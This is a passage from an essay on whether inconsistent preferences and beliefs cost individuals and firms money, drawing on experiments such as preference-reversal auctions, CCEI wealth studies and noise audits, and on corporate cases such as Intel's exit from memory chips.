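Outside the laboratory, hardly anyone runs money pumps on consumers. Loomes and colleagues point out that people meet transparent ones mainly in confidence tricks. A simple rule, like ignoring offers from strangers at the door, probably protects people from these tricks, and consistent preferences have little to do with it.

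Loomes and colleagues had 175 students buy and sell two bets in small auctions to test the effect of ordinary market experience. The long shot had a 19% chance of paying £18, and the safe bet had an 81% chance of paying £4. Each auction ran six times, and after each round the students learned the price and whether they had traded. At the end, they chose between the two bets.

| Prices from | Usual reversals, round 1 | Usual reversals, round 6 | Opposite reversals, round 1 | Opposite reversals, round 6 |
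|---|---|---|---|---|
| selling auctions | 49 | 42 | 10 | 19 |
| buying auctions | 39 | 41 | 10 | 12 |

The total number of reversals went up slightly in both kinds of auction. This may be partly because only some errors cost people money in an auction. Suppose a bet is worth £4 to a seller but she asks for £6. If the market price is £5, she misses a sale that would have left her £1 better off, and she may ask for less next time. If the price is £3, she wouldn't have wanted to sell anyway, and if it is £7, she sells at £7 despite her mistake. In both cases the error costs her nothing, so she has no reason to correct it.

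Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had found that reversals became less common over repeated auctions. But their auctions set the price at the low end of what sellers asked, and people tend to move their own asking prices towards whatever price they have just seen. This would lower the inflated prices they ask for long shots and make them look more consistent, even if they had learned nothing about their own preferences. Loomes and colleagues set the price at the median to avoid this problem.

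People therefore seem to drop an inconsistency when they can see it costing them money, and to keep it otherwise. Real stakes alone didn't remove the inconsistency in Grether and Plott's experiment, probably because nobody had shown the participants a loss. But an inconsistency could cost people money too slowly for them to notice. If someone's sense of what things are worth shifts from one week to the next, she will sometimes pay too much, with no experimenter there to point it out.

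### A score for consistency

Detecting such losses requires a measure of consistency that works for ordinary spending. The usual measure is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), a score from 0 to 1 that shows how close a set of budget choices comes to maximizing some utility function, with 1 meaning full consistency.

Suppose someone spends €10 on tea and coffee on each of two days. On Monday tea costs €1 a packet and coffee €2, and she buys two packets of tea and four of coffee. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys four packets of tea and two of coffee. The table shows what each basket would have cost on each day.

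| | Monday's basket (2 tea, 4 coffee) | Tuesday's basket (4 tea, 2 coffee) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's prices | €10, bought | €8 |
| Tuesday's prices | €8 | €10, bought |

On both Monday and Tuesday, a shopper could have bought the other day's basket and kept €2. Her Monday purchase therefore suggests that she prefers Monday's basket, but her Tuesday purchase suggests that she prefers Tuesday's. If she prefers more to less, no stable preferences explain both purchases.

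The CCEI measures how far her budgets would have to shrink for the conflict to disappear. If she had only had €8 each day, the basket she turned down would have used up all her money, and turning it down would no longer have meant passing up a bargain. Her score is therefore 8/10, or 0.8. In general, basket $x^i$, bought at prices $p^i$, counts as preferred to basket $x^j$ at level $e$ only if

$$e\,(p^i\cdot x^i)\ \ge\ p^i\cdot x^j$$

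and the CCEI is the largest $e$ at which these comparisons don't contradict each other. A trader could profit from the same conflict. If the prices kept alternating, he could buy each basket on the day it costs €8 and sell it to her on the day she pays €10, which would earn him €4 for every €20 she spends.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave this kind of test to 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices on a computer, each time dividing points between two accounts. They knew that only one account would pay out and that each had an equal chance. The exchange rate between the accounts changed between choices, like the prices of tea and coffee. At the end, the computer picked one choice at random and paid it out at €0.25 per point.

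The average score was 0.881, meaning that participants' budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions. About 23% of participants never contradicted themselves. Choi and colleagues also simulated people who choose at random, and they averaged 0.659. Younger people scored about 0.05 higher than older people, and people with high incomes scored about 0.03 higher than people with low incomes.

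People can score high and still choose badly. Someone who put every point in the first account, whatever the exchange rate, would score a perfect 1, even though half the time the other account would have given her a higher payoff with the same probability. A high score also doesn't show that someone maximizes expected utility, because the test accepts any utility function. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2018) reanalyzed this experiment and two others of similar size, and found that people with high CCEI scores varied widely in how close they came to expected utility. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that, on a test of the same kind, a worm with about 300 nerve cells also chooses as if it maximized utility.

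### Consistency and wealth

Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with household wealth. Their main analysis covers 517 households and uses the score of whoever handles the household's finances. Among households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structures, those with a score one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19% more wealth, depending on the details of the analysis. For a household with €93,000, about the median, 18% more is roughly €17,000.

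Choi and colleagues tested whether other factors could explain this result. They controlled for the household's income from two and four years earlier, in case current income was a poor guide to how much people had been able to save, and for willingness to take risks, conscientiousness and how long people expected to live. None of this changed the estimate much. A three-question reasoning test did predict wealth, with about 12% more for each correct answer, but it explained only part of the link between consistency and wealth. Three questions are a crude measure of intelligence, so a better test might have explained more. The estimate is also imprecise, and when they analyzed wealth in euros instead of percentages, it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

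The study can't show that incoherence caused the 15 to 19% difference in wealth. Choi and colleagues treat the score as a sign of a more general ability to make good decisions. Part of their evidence is that people with higher scores kept less of their wealth in bank accounts with low returns and were more likely to own a home, which has large tax advantages in the Netherlands. But someone can rent all her life and keep her savings in the bank without ever contradicting herself. If these decisions explain the difference in wealth, then people lost money by choosing badly, and their contradictions in the experiment were only a symptom of whatever made them choose badly.

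Handling money may also make people more consistent. In *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality*, List and Millimet (2005) arranged for some of a group of more than 380 children and teenagers to get market experience, and tested how consistently the group chose. List and Millimet (2004) conclude in *The Market* that markets are a catalyst for rationality. People with more money probably have more practice in spending and investing it, and that practice may have raised their scores.

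Still, the Dutch results make it hard to believe that inconsistency is generally harmless. They fit the arbitrage experiments quite well if the losses from poor decisions mostly come slowly and without explanation, since people would then have little chance to learn from them.

### Coherent beliefs and accurate beliefs

Beliefs can be incoherent too. For example, a forecaster might give rain a 70% chance and dry weather a 40% chance, even though the two have to add up to 100%. The Brier score, a common way of grading forecasts, squares the difference between each stated chance and the outcome (1 for what happened, 0 for what didn't) and adds up the results. Lower scores are better.

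| Chance of rain, chance of dry weather | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 40% | 0.250 | 0.850 |
| 65%, 35% | 0.245 | 0.845 |
| 5%, 95% | 1.805 | 0.005 |

Taking five points off both numbers makes the forecast coherent and improves its score whether or not it rains. Incoherence therefore always worsens the score here, but only by 0.005. The third forecast is coherent but scores very badly when it rains.

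Arkes and colleagues give a more serious example. A person's beliefs are coherent if they give a 99% chance that HIV doesn't cause AIDS and a 1% chance that it does. A similar belief in Thabo Mbeki's government in South Africa delayed a treatment program, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who gave a 99.9% chance that HIV does cause AIDS and a 1% chance that it doesn't would be incoherent, but would have started the program.

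Apparently only one study has compared the coherence and accuracy of people's beliefs about an important decision. It asked 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, how common prostate cancer is, how accurate the standard blood test is, and how likely a man is to have the disease given his result. Under probability theory, the other answers determine the last one, so a person's answers can contradict each other. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

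This is probably weaker evidence about forecasters than it seems. Economists know the arithmetic of probability but have no particular reason to know about prostate cancer, so in this group the two kinds of knowledge were largely unrelated. People who forecast in their own field learn the facts and the arithmetic together, so the more coherent among them may well be more accurate.

### When inconsistency pays, or only seems to be there

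In one large experiment, inconsistent people had higher expected payoffs than consistent ones. Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010), in *Inconsistency Pays?*, gave 881 Canadians 40 choices between money sooner and more money later, and 32 choices involving risk. They counted people as time-inconsistent if their willingness to wait a month or a year depended on when the wait began. By this standard, 758 were inconsistent at least once. Over all 72 choices, the time-inconsistent people's expected payoffs were $213 higher than those of the consistent people. People who violated expected utility theory had expected payoffs $112 higher than people who didn't. Both differences remained after Berg and colleagues controlled for risk-taking, household income and success in school, though the second shrank by about half.

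This is because most of the consistent people were consistently impatient or consistently afraid of risk. In one comparison, 302 people gave the same answers whether a month's wait began today or a year from today. More than a third of them refused every offer to wait, preferring $65 immediately to about $76 a month later. Among the 579 people whose answers changed, 42.5% accepted every offer when the wait was a year away, and they gained because they were patient at least some of the time.

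But somebody who always waited would also be perfectly consistent, and would have earned the most on these questions. The experiment therefore shows that consistency doesn't help someone whose preferences consistently cost them money, not that inconsistency makes money. Berg and colleagues describe a man who spends his whole paycheck on a party every payday. He is time-consistent, and would violate the axiom if he started to save.

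In other cases, the inconsistency disappears when we consider the agent's goal. Arkes and colleagues discuss an example by Houston, McNamara and Steer, in which an animal must survive the winter. It can store up to 40 units of energy, uses one unit per period and dies if it runs out. It can look for food in three places, and finding food gives it two units.

| Patch | Chance of finding food | Chance of death from a predator | Average change in reserves |
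|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | none | 0 |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 | +0.1 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 | +0.5 |

When its reserves are between 15 and 38, the animal survives best if it chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. These choices form a circle like the fruit trader's, but they make sense if the animal has to live with the same two patches all winter. With only A and B, it should build up its reserves at B while it can, because B refills them slowly and a run of bad luck could starve it. With A and C, it can stay safe at A, because a few trips to C would refill its reserves if they ran low. Choosing A with C to fall back on is different from choosing A with B to fall back on, and the animal's goal is survival throughout.

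The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* describes a property developer in a similar position, who renovates one house at a time. She might buy house B over house A if only those two were for sale, but buy A if house C were for sale too. A might take less time to renovate, for example, which would let her start on C sooner.

In an example from Amartya Sen, a polite guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket and takes nothing. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one. Adding an apple he doesn't take changes his choice between the other apple and nothing, which violates a standard rule of consistent choice. But he follows the same policy in both cases, never taking the last apple.

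Explanations like these are risky because a generous enough description makes any behavior consistent, as Shah showed with the robot that only twitches. The explanations for the animal and the guest are convincing because survival and politeness are familiar goals, and because one could predict from those goals what each would do. The student in Oregon cannot be explained this way, because he wanted points and his answers would have lost him some.

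Some real inconsistencies are still worth tolerating. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* compares two rules for buying a car. The first is to take the cheapest automatic, which never leads to circular choices but means accepting a much more dangerous car to save a few dollars. The second is to take the safer car when prices differ by less than $1,000, and the cheaper one otherwise. Suppose car A costs $19,000 and has four stars for safety, B costs $18,600 and has two and a half, and C costs $17,800 and has one. The second rule picks A over B and B over C for safety, but C over A because C is $1,200 cheaper. This rule usually gives better results than the first, although its choices are sometimes circular.

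She could look for a rule with neither fault, but thinking takes time. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances. That makes 3,000 beliefs and about 4.5 million pairs. Checking every pair for contradictions would take about 1,250 hours at one second each.

### How inconsistent people finish long projects

Circular choices between cars are a minor problem for someone who wants to write a book. It is much worse if she keeps deciding to write and then keeps deciding not to. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, explains this kind of reversal by the way a reward's value falls with delay. In the usual formula, a reward of size $A$ that is $D$ days away has a present value of

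$$V=\frac{A}{1+kD}$$

where $k$ measures impatience. Suppose that $k$ is 0.2, that a party is worth 50 to the writer, and that finishing her chapter is worth 100 but would come ten days after the party. Ten days before the party, the party is worth 50/3 ≈ 17 to her and the chapter 100/5 = 20, so she plans to skip the party and write. On the night itself, the party is worth 50 and the chapter only 100/3 ≈ 33, so she goes.

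How common this is depends on what people are choosing between. Ainslie cites scores of experiments in which people switched to the smaller reward as it came closer. Berg and colleagues found that, in choices about money, people became more patient about as often as they became less patient. In *Working Over Time* (2013), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger also found very little inconsistency over money, but considerably more when the same people decided when to do unpleasant work. Inconsistency about work is a problem for long projects because they consist mostly of work.

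A deadline helps by bringing a consequence closer. If the writer has to show the chapter to her editor four days after the party, and cares about that as much as about finishing, then showing it is worth 100/1.8 ≈ 56 to her on the night of the party. She stays home, although her impatience hasn't changed. People also restrict themselves on purpose. Berg and colleagues cite a study of a bank in the Philippines that offered savings accounts with the usual interest but limits on what customers could do with the money. Customers with inconsistent time preferences were especially likely to want these accounts.

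Written plans work partly by reducing the number of decisions. The inconsistencies in the experiments appeared because researchers asked people the same question more than once, in different words or on different days. A writer who decides in January that she works every morning until noon doesn't have to decide each morning whether she feels like it. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* describes the same habit in a shopper who compares cereals carefully once and then buys the same one every week. The writer can also reread her reasons in the plan on days when other reasons come to mind more easily.

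Other people can notice contradictions that a person has missed in their own thinking or work. An editor who asks a writer why chapter three contradicts chapter one is doing what Lichtenstein did for the students she interviewed. A co-author who is waiting for a draft also makes it awkward to abandon the project on a whim.

Most projects can also absorb some waste. A builder who wastes an eighth of his bricks because he keeps changing his mind about the kitchen can buy more and still finish the house. Nobody follows him around offering trades that turn each change of mind into another loss. If he puts a wall in the wrong place, he will probably notice when the door doesn't open.

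Saving for retirement offers much less help of this kind. The deadline is decades away, nothing immediately stops people when they make a mistake, and they only do it once. This may partly explain why people who choose more consistently in a short experiment tend to be wealthier, even though preference reversals disappear after a few rounds with an experimenter who takes people's money.

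## How firms come to act inconsistently

Putting people together in a firm creates inconsistencies that none of them has alone. They could also catch each other's contradictions, as an editor does for a writer, which might make the firm more consistent than the people who work in it.

Some of these inconsistencies are in the firm's goals, and others are only in its execution. One way to tell them apart is to imagine showing the managers everything the firm is doing. If they would soon agree on what the mistake was, the firm had a clear goal and was pursuing it badly. If they would keep disagreeing about what the firm should be doing, it had no single goal. A firm without a single goal is a much better counterexample to the prediction that capable AI will be coherent, because a firm that pursues a clear goal badly is still roughly the kind of agent that people who make this prediction have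 in mind.

### Votes that go in circles

Suppose that a company can afford only one of three projects, and that its divisions rank them like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | factory | laboratory | advertising campaign |
| Research | laboratory | advertising campaign | factory |
| Sales | advertising campaign | factory | laboratory |

Manufacturing and sales prefer the factory to the laboratory, manufacturing and research prefer the laboratory to the campaign, and research and sales prefer the campaign to the factory. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. Each division ranks the options consistently, but the majority's preferences are circular, like the fruit trader's. If the company keeps reopening the question and wastes $1 million on plans each time it changes its mind, it can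 go from the laboratory to the factory, then to the campaign and back to the laboratory, and lose $3 million without anyone exploiting it.

If the company votes only twice, the result depends on the order. If the first vote is between the factory and the laboratory, the factory wins and then loses to the campaign. If the first vote is between the laboratory and the campaign, the laboratory wins and then loses to the factory. The project that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the outcome.

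If each division were equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, the chance of a cycle would be about 6% (12 of 216 combinations). But real divisions don't rank projects at random. If the only question is how much to spend on advertising, and each division prefers amounts closer to its own favorite, majority votes can't produce a cycle. Cycles need options that differ in more than one way, as large projects usually do. Firms also rarely settle their strategy by a formal vote, so the example shows that cycles can happen but not how often. Still, a leadership team that drops its plan whenever most members prefer another is following much the same procedure as a majority vote.

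A cleverer voting system wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a method for ranking three or more options works for all possible rankings by the members, respects their unanimous preferences, and compares two options only by how the members rank those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any such method will either fail to produce a consistent ranking in some cases or always copy the strict preferences of one particular member. A firm can choose to copy one member by leaving the decision to its chief executive, but nobody can personally make every decision in a large firm.

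The cycle is an inconsistency in goals, because the three divisions would still disagree about what to build however long they studied the table.

### Reasons that contradict the decision

Imagine next that three directors agree to launch a product if, and only if, enough people would buy it and the company could make it cheaply. They answer the questions as follows:

| | Would enough people buy it? | Could we make it cheaply? | Should we launch it? |
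|---|---|---|---|
| First director | yes | yes | yes |
| Second director | yes | no | no |
| Third director | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Most of the directors think people would buy the product, and most think the company could make it cheaply. Their rule is to launch a product if both are true, but most of them oppose launching this one.

Christian List and Philip Pettit analyzed this problem, the discursive dilemma, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) and proved that it extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent answers to connected questions like these if it accepts every consistent set of opinions, weights all members equally and treats all questions the same way.

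The company could vote only on the reasons and then do whatever follows from them, but in this case it would launch a product that two of its three directors oppose. It could vote only on the launch, but then it would have no agreed reasons to apply to the next product. Real companies may not notice that they have to choose, because the questions come up at different times. The directors might approve a sales forecast in January and a cost estimate in March, then reject the launch in June, after the sales department has hired people and the factory has bought machines.

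Unlike the divisions with their three projects, these directors want the same thing. If someone showed them the table, they could go back and check whether the second director is right about the costs. The company's decision contradicts its beliefs, so this is a problem of execution.

### What managers stand to lose

The economist Richard Thaler once asked 23 executives of a print media company, each running a separate division, whether they would accept an investment with an even chance of making $2 million or losing $1 million. Only three said they would. Thaler then asked the chief executive how many of the 23 investments he would want if their outcomes were independent. He wanted all of them. Enterprise Garage's *The “narrow framing” and “dumb principal” problem in corporate innovation* retells the story from Thaler's book *Misbehaving*.

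The chief executive had good reason to want them. Each investment is worth $0.5 million on average, so all 23 together are worth $11.5 million. If $k$ of them succeed, the company makes $2k-(23-k)=3k-23$ million dollars, which is a loss only if $k$ is 7 or less. The chance of this is

$$P(\text{loss})=\frac{1}{2^{23}}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{23}{k}=\frac{390{,}656}{8{,}388{,}608}\approx 4.7\%$$

With only the three investments that the executives would accept, the company can expect $1.5 million, and it loses money if all three fail, which has a chance of one in eight. The executives' caution therefore cost the company $10 million on average and also made an overall loss more likely. (It did limit the worst case to a loss of $3 million instead of $23 million.)

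The calculation depends on the investments being independent. All of these divisions were in print media, and if readers abandoned print, many of the projects might fail together. If all of them succeed or fail together, the company has a 50% chance of losing $23 million. The executives were probably worried about their own jobs instead. They told Thaler that a success would earn them a pat on the back or a bonus of at most three months' salary, but they could lose their jobs after a failure. With even odds, the investment is good for an executive only if losing the job would cost less than three months' salary, so each refusal was consistent with what the executive wanted.

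Other managers are cautious too. *Why Are Large Company Leaders So Risk Averse?* (an article by Dan Lovallo and colleagues, reposted under this title by Low, 2020) reports a survey of 1,500 managers about a $100 million investment that would either return $400 million or lose everything. The investment would break even on average with a 75% chance of loss, but the managers would accept only an 18% chance on average. When the investment was $10 million and the return $40 million, they would accept 19%. A large company can survive the smaller loss much more easily, so its managers should have been more willing to risk it. Concern for their own careers could explain why the size hardly mattered.

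Lovallo and colleagues also estimated what this costs. They compared one high-performing company's investments over a year with those that would have suited its chief executive's attitude to risk, and found a 32% difference in value. The estimate comes from consultants, covers a single company, and assumes that the chief executive's attitude is the right one.

Incentives can also make managers too bold. At another company, business unit heads' pay depended partly on how much capital they invested. The analysts who forecast the returns reported to the unit heads, and invariably raised their forecasts so that more projects gained approval.

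In *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, Rabin and Bazerman (2019) work out what happens when one company has both attitudes. An executive has two meetings in one morning. In the first, she must choose between a certain profit of $70 million and an even chance of $64 million or $78 million. In the second, she can accept or turn down a project with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $6 million. She might well accept the risk in the first meeting, where the company makes a large profit either way, and refuse it in the second, where the company could lose money. The table compares this with the opposite pair of decisions.

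| Where she takes the risk | Total profit if it goes well | Total profit if it goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| only in the first meeting | $78 million | $64 million |
| only in the second meeting | $80 million | $64 million |

The first pair of decisions is worse in one case and no better in the other, so it is a dominated strategy, which a capable agent should avoid according to money pump arguments. Tversky and Kahneman found that people make this mistake even when both decisions are on the same sheet of paper. But when Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker showed people the combined outcomes, nobody chose the dominated pair. In a company, one decision may be made by a sales department that wants to close deals and the other by a legal department that wants to avoid trouble, and nobody may ever look at the combined outcomes. Rabin and Bazerman think organizations are probably more prone to this than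 individuals, though they don't measure how much real companies lose.

These are failures of execution, at least if the company's goal is profit. The chief executive in Thaler's story knew what he wanted as soon as he heard about all 23 investments. Enterprise Garage blames him more than the executives, because he ran a company that punished them for taking the risks he wanted.

### One goal at a time

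In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March describe the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, customers and others who want different things. The firm has separate targets for things such as sales, stock levels, production and profit, and it pays attention to whichever target it is missing. The members of the coalition don't first agree on how much of one goal to give up for another.

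Customers of a hypothetical furniture factory complain about late deliveries. The managers switch to making small batches to order, which pleases the customers but means resetting the machines several times a day. Six months later, costs are above target, so the managers go back to large batches. Deliveries become late again, and the customers complain. This resembles the company that cycled through three chief executives, except that here the same people are in charge throughout. Each decision solves the problem that has everyone's attention at the time, and nobody has to decide how many late deliveries a given saving is worth.

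Cyert and March regard this as a normal way for organizations to live with conflict. The arrangement lasts partly because the goals rarely come up at the same meeting, and partly because most firms have some spare money and time to absorb the waste. The inconsistency is in the firm's goals, since the sales and production managers would still disagree if someone made them settle the matter.

A firm like this can still be very predictable. Cyert and March also studied one department of a large store, where staff priced ordinary goods by dividing the cost by 0.6 and moving to the nearest price that ended in 95 cents. An item that cost the store $3 would sell for $4.95. A computer program with a few such rules predicted the exact price of 188 out of 197 items. Learning the store's rules was a better way to predict what it would do next than trying to work out what it was maximizing.

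Michael Cohen, March and Johan Olsen went further in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972). They were interested in organizations, especially universities, whose members have unclear goals, don't really understand how the organization works and drift in and out of its decisions. In their model, a decision is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever they happen to be carrying. It has four inputs:

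- Problems, which can be anything that worries someone inside or outside the organization.
- Solutions, which often exist before anyone has a problem for them, like a new computer system that its supporters want to use for something.
- Participants, who have limited energy and other things to do.
- Choice opportunities, which are occasions when the organization has to decide something, such as hiring a person or approving a budget.

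A firm's decision may not solve any problem. Suppose a committee is meeting about a new office building. People who are unhappy about parking, pay and working from home come to raise these problems, and the committee gets stuck. Then the people who care about working from home take their problem to another meeting, about new software. The committee can now approve the building, although nobody has solved the problem that was holding it up. Cohen, March and Olsen call this flight. They call it oversight when a committee decides quickly, before anyone raises a problem, and resolution when it works through the problems.

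They tested the idea in a computer simulation with 10 choices, 20 problems and 10 participants over 20 periods. In each period, every problem and every participant moved to whichever open choice seemed closest to a decision, out of those they had access to. Each problem increased the energy that a choice required, and the organization made the choice once

$$0.6\times\text{energy spent so far}\ \ge\ \text{energy required by the attached problems}$$

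If two problems each require 2.2 units, the participants have to put in about 7.3 units to reach a decision. If one problem leaves, about 3.7 is enough. Across 324 runs with different structures and workloads, resolution was the most common way of deciding only when problems had little freedom to move or, in a few cases, when the workload was light.

A simulation can't show how often real firms behave like this, and this one is simpler than the theory. It represents solutions only by a fixed number, 0.6. Jonathan Bendor, Terry Moe and Kenneth Shotts complained in *Recycling the Garbage Can* (2001) that the participants, who all follow the same rule, tend to move from choice to choice together, which is not what the theory describes. The model also describes a university better than a factory with monthly sales targets. Where it does apply, the inconsistency is more basic than in Cyert and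 March's firm, where managers have definite goals that conflict. In the garbage can, people may discover what they want only by seeing what they have decided.

### Rules of thumb

Firms can also get into trouble by applying one rule everywhere. An example is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a firm reduces the value of future money. A project that pays $1 a year forever is worth $1 divided by the rate, and riskier projects call for higher rates. Suppose that a company uses 10% for everything:

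| Project paying $1 a year | Appropriate rate | Value at that rate | Value at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 8% | $12.50 | $10 |
| Risky | 12.5% | $8 | $10 |

The company invests too little in the safe project and too much in the risky one. It is also open to something like arbitrage. A trader could buy the safe project from it for $10 and sell it the risky one for $10, which would cost the company $4.50 in value.

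Surveys had found that most firms use a single discount rate across all their divisions. In *The WACC Fallacy*, Krüger, Landier and Thesmar (2011) tested whether this affects investment, using about 23,000 yearly observations of the smaller divisions of American conglomerates from 1987 to 2007. (WACC stands for weighted average cost of capital, the usual basis for a firm's discount rate.) They measured each division's risk by its industry's beta, which is how strongly the industry's shares move with the stock market. If firms set a suitable rate for each division, the beta of the largest division should make no difference to investment in the others. In fact, smaller divisions invested more when they were riskier than the largest division and less when they were safer. A typical difference in risk, equivalent to about 1.4 percentage points in the discount rate, changed a division's investment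 by about 10% of the average.

To estimate the cost, Krüger and colleagues looked at 6,366 acquisitions in which the buyer and the target were in different industries. A buyer that applies its own low rate to a riskier target will pay too much. Over the seven days around the announcement, shares of buyers with riskier targets did about 0.8% worse than shares of buyers with safer targets. This comes to about $16 million per deal, or 8% of the average target's value. In 627 deals between publicly traded companies, the loss was about $170 million, or 9%. The owners of risky companies seem to collect a good part of what the trader in the example would. The estimate assumes that the stock market judges these deals correctly, or at least doesn't make the same mistake as the buyers.

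Krüger and colleagues think that managers use one rate mainly because using several is hard to understand and organize. Consistent with this, the distortion was weaker in larger divisions, in firms whose divisions differed more in risk, and in firms whose chief executive owned more than 1% of the shares, all of which make the mistake more expensive for the firm or its chief executive. It also weakened over the years, perhaps because more managers had studied finance. On this explanation, the problem is one of execution. They also consider whether a powerful main division imposes its own high rate on safer divisions to keep more cash for itself, in which case the single rate would be a sign of conflicting goals. The distortion was easier to detect when the main division was the riskier one, although the data are also consistent with it being equally large in both cases.

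Retail chains have a similar habit with prices. In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019) found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, although the stores have very different customers and competitors. They used estimates of how strongly customers in each place respond to prices to work out the most profitable prices. By their estimate, the median chain gives up $16 million a year in profit by not charging those prices. An earlier version of the study put the loss at 7 to 9% of profits, according to the NBER's *The Effects of Uniform Pricing by US Retail Chains*.

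Chains might not notice what they lose by charging the same price everywhere, because the loss is small and no manager sees the money the chain would have made otherwise. For example, if a jar of sauce costs a chain $1, and a 1% rise in its price reduces sales by 2% in one store and 3% in another, the most profitable prices are $2.00 in the first store and $1.50 in the second. If the chain charges $1.70 in both, it loses about 3% of its profit on the sauce in the first store and 4% in the second. These losses are small because profit changes slowly near the best price. A manager would also need a lot of data to learn how one store's customers respond to the price of one sauce, and local prices based on bad estimates could earn less than a uniform price. The $16 million is therefore probably more than chains could gain.

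Differences in average prices between chains roughly match what would be most profitable, so chains apparently know their customers in general, but they don't adjust prices to each store. DellaVigna and Gentzkow suggest managerial inertia and concern for the brand as explanations. Inertia would be poor execution, but a chain that accepts lower profits now to keep customers' trust in its prices may not be making a mistake.

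Both habits would easily pass some tests of consistency. A chain that charges $1.70 everywhere is more uniform than one that charges $2.00 in some places and $1.50 in others, but only the second chain's prices all serve the same goal.

### Two quotes for the same client

Sometimes a firm has no rule and leaves the decision to whoever is available. Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues studied this at an insurance company, where underwriters decide how much to charge a client. They gave 50 underwriters the same facts and compared their quotes, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Noisy Business of the Law and Insurance Claims* (2019). They also had the company's claims adjusters value identical claims. Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call such a study a noise audit in *Noise* (2021).

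The company's executives had expected differences of around 10%. The median difference was 55% between two underwriters and 43% between two claims adjusters, as strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports. The percentage is the gap between two quotes divided by their average. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem Noise* gives an example with quotes of $9,500 and $16,700:

$$\frac{16{,}700-9{,}500}{(16{,}700+9{,}500)/2}=\frac{7{,}200}{13{,}100}\approx 55\%$$

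Such errors do not cancel out, even when the quotes are correct on average. Suppose the right price is $13,100, midway between the two quotes. As Kahneman explains in Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*, a client who gets the high quote will probably go to a competitor, while a client who gets the low one may cost the company more than he pays. If the first client leaves and the second stays, the company has lost a profitable customer and undercharged the other by $3,600. One senior executive who knew the business put the annual cost of noise in underwriting at hundreds of millions of dollars, though this was an estimate rather than a measurement.

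The company in this example would have an error-incoherence of 1 on the measure that Hägele and colleagues use for language models, because all of its error comes from variation. Yet each underwriter might always give the same quote for the same case, and the variation could come entirely from which underwriter picks up the file.

This is the clearest case of poor execution, since all the underwriters are trying to find the right price and none of them wants the quote to depend on who makes it. The company could have discovered the problem at any time by giving the same case to two underwriters. But each client normally deals with only one, so nobody sees what a colleague would have quoted.

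## How firms reach large goals with an inconsistent strategy

In the early 1980s, Intel's leaders still described it as a memory company, although its factories made fewer and fewer memory chips. This contradiction lasted for years and involved most of the company, yet Intel later became one of the most successful firms in the world. In 1994, Robert Burgelman, a management scholar at Stanford, published a study of how Intel left the memory business.

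### Intel's exit from memory chips

In 1970, two years after its founding, Intel launched a DRAM (dynamic random access memory), a chip that holds the data a computer is currently working on. Intel soon dominated the market, but its share fell from over 80% at one point in the 1970s to 2 or 3% by 1984, according to Rumelt in *Intel's Fall From Grace*. Japanese firms had more automated factories and controlled their processes more tightly, so fewer of their chips were defective.

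Intel also made microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. This business grew out of an order from Busicom, a second-tier Japanese calculator company. Christensen and Donovan (2008) use the order as an example of how a firm's strategy can emerge from everyday decisions about priorities that nobody sees as strategic at the time.

At the end of 1984, Intel's top managers were still debating whether to give up DRAM memory chips. They considered DRAMs critical, though the chips had been a minor part of Intel's products for five years (Burgelman 2005, *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision*). Andy Grove, then Intel's president, later wrote that even ten years into the business "Intel still stood for memories" (quoted in Commoncog).

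Meanwhile, people lower down were moving the factories to other products. Intel made its various chips on much the same equipment, starting from thin slices of silicon called wafers, and it could start only so many wafers a month. The staff who planned production gave this capacity to the products that earned the most per wafer:

$$\text{margin per wafer}=\text{working chips per wafer}\times\text{margin per chip}$$

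Some made-up numbers show how this rule responds to a price war in DRAMs.

| | Working chips per wafer | Margin per chip | Margin per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM before the price war | 200 | $5 | $1,000 |
| DRAM during the price war | 200 | $1 | $200 |
| Microprocessor | 50 | $15 | $750 |

Before the price war, Intel's planners fill the DRAM orders first. Afterwards, a wafer of microprocessors earns almost four times as much as a wafer of DRAMs, so they fill the microprocessor orders first. To make this choice, they need to know prices, costs and how many chips on each wafer work, but they don't need an opinion on what kind of company Intel should be.

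Intel's top managers did need a strategy, but they disagreed about what it should be. Some sensed that the old one no longer made sense but had competing ideas for a new one, while another important group still thought Intel couldn't do without DRAMs. They had all seen the sales figures, so the problem was a conflict over goals and not just poor execution. The conflict affected how Intel used its resources, not just what executives said in speeches, and large amounts kept going to DRAMs.

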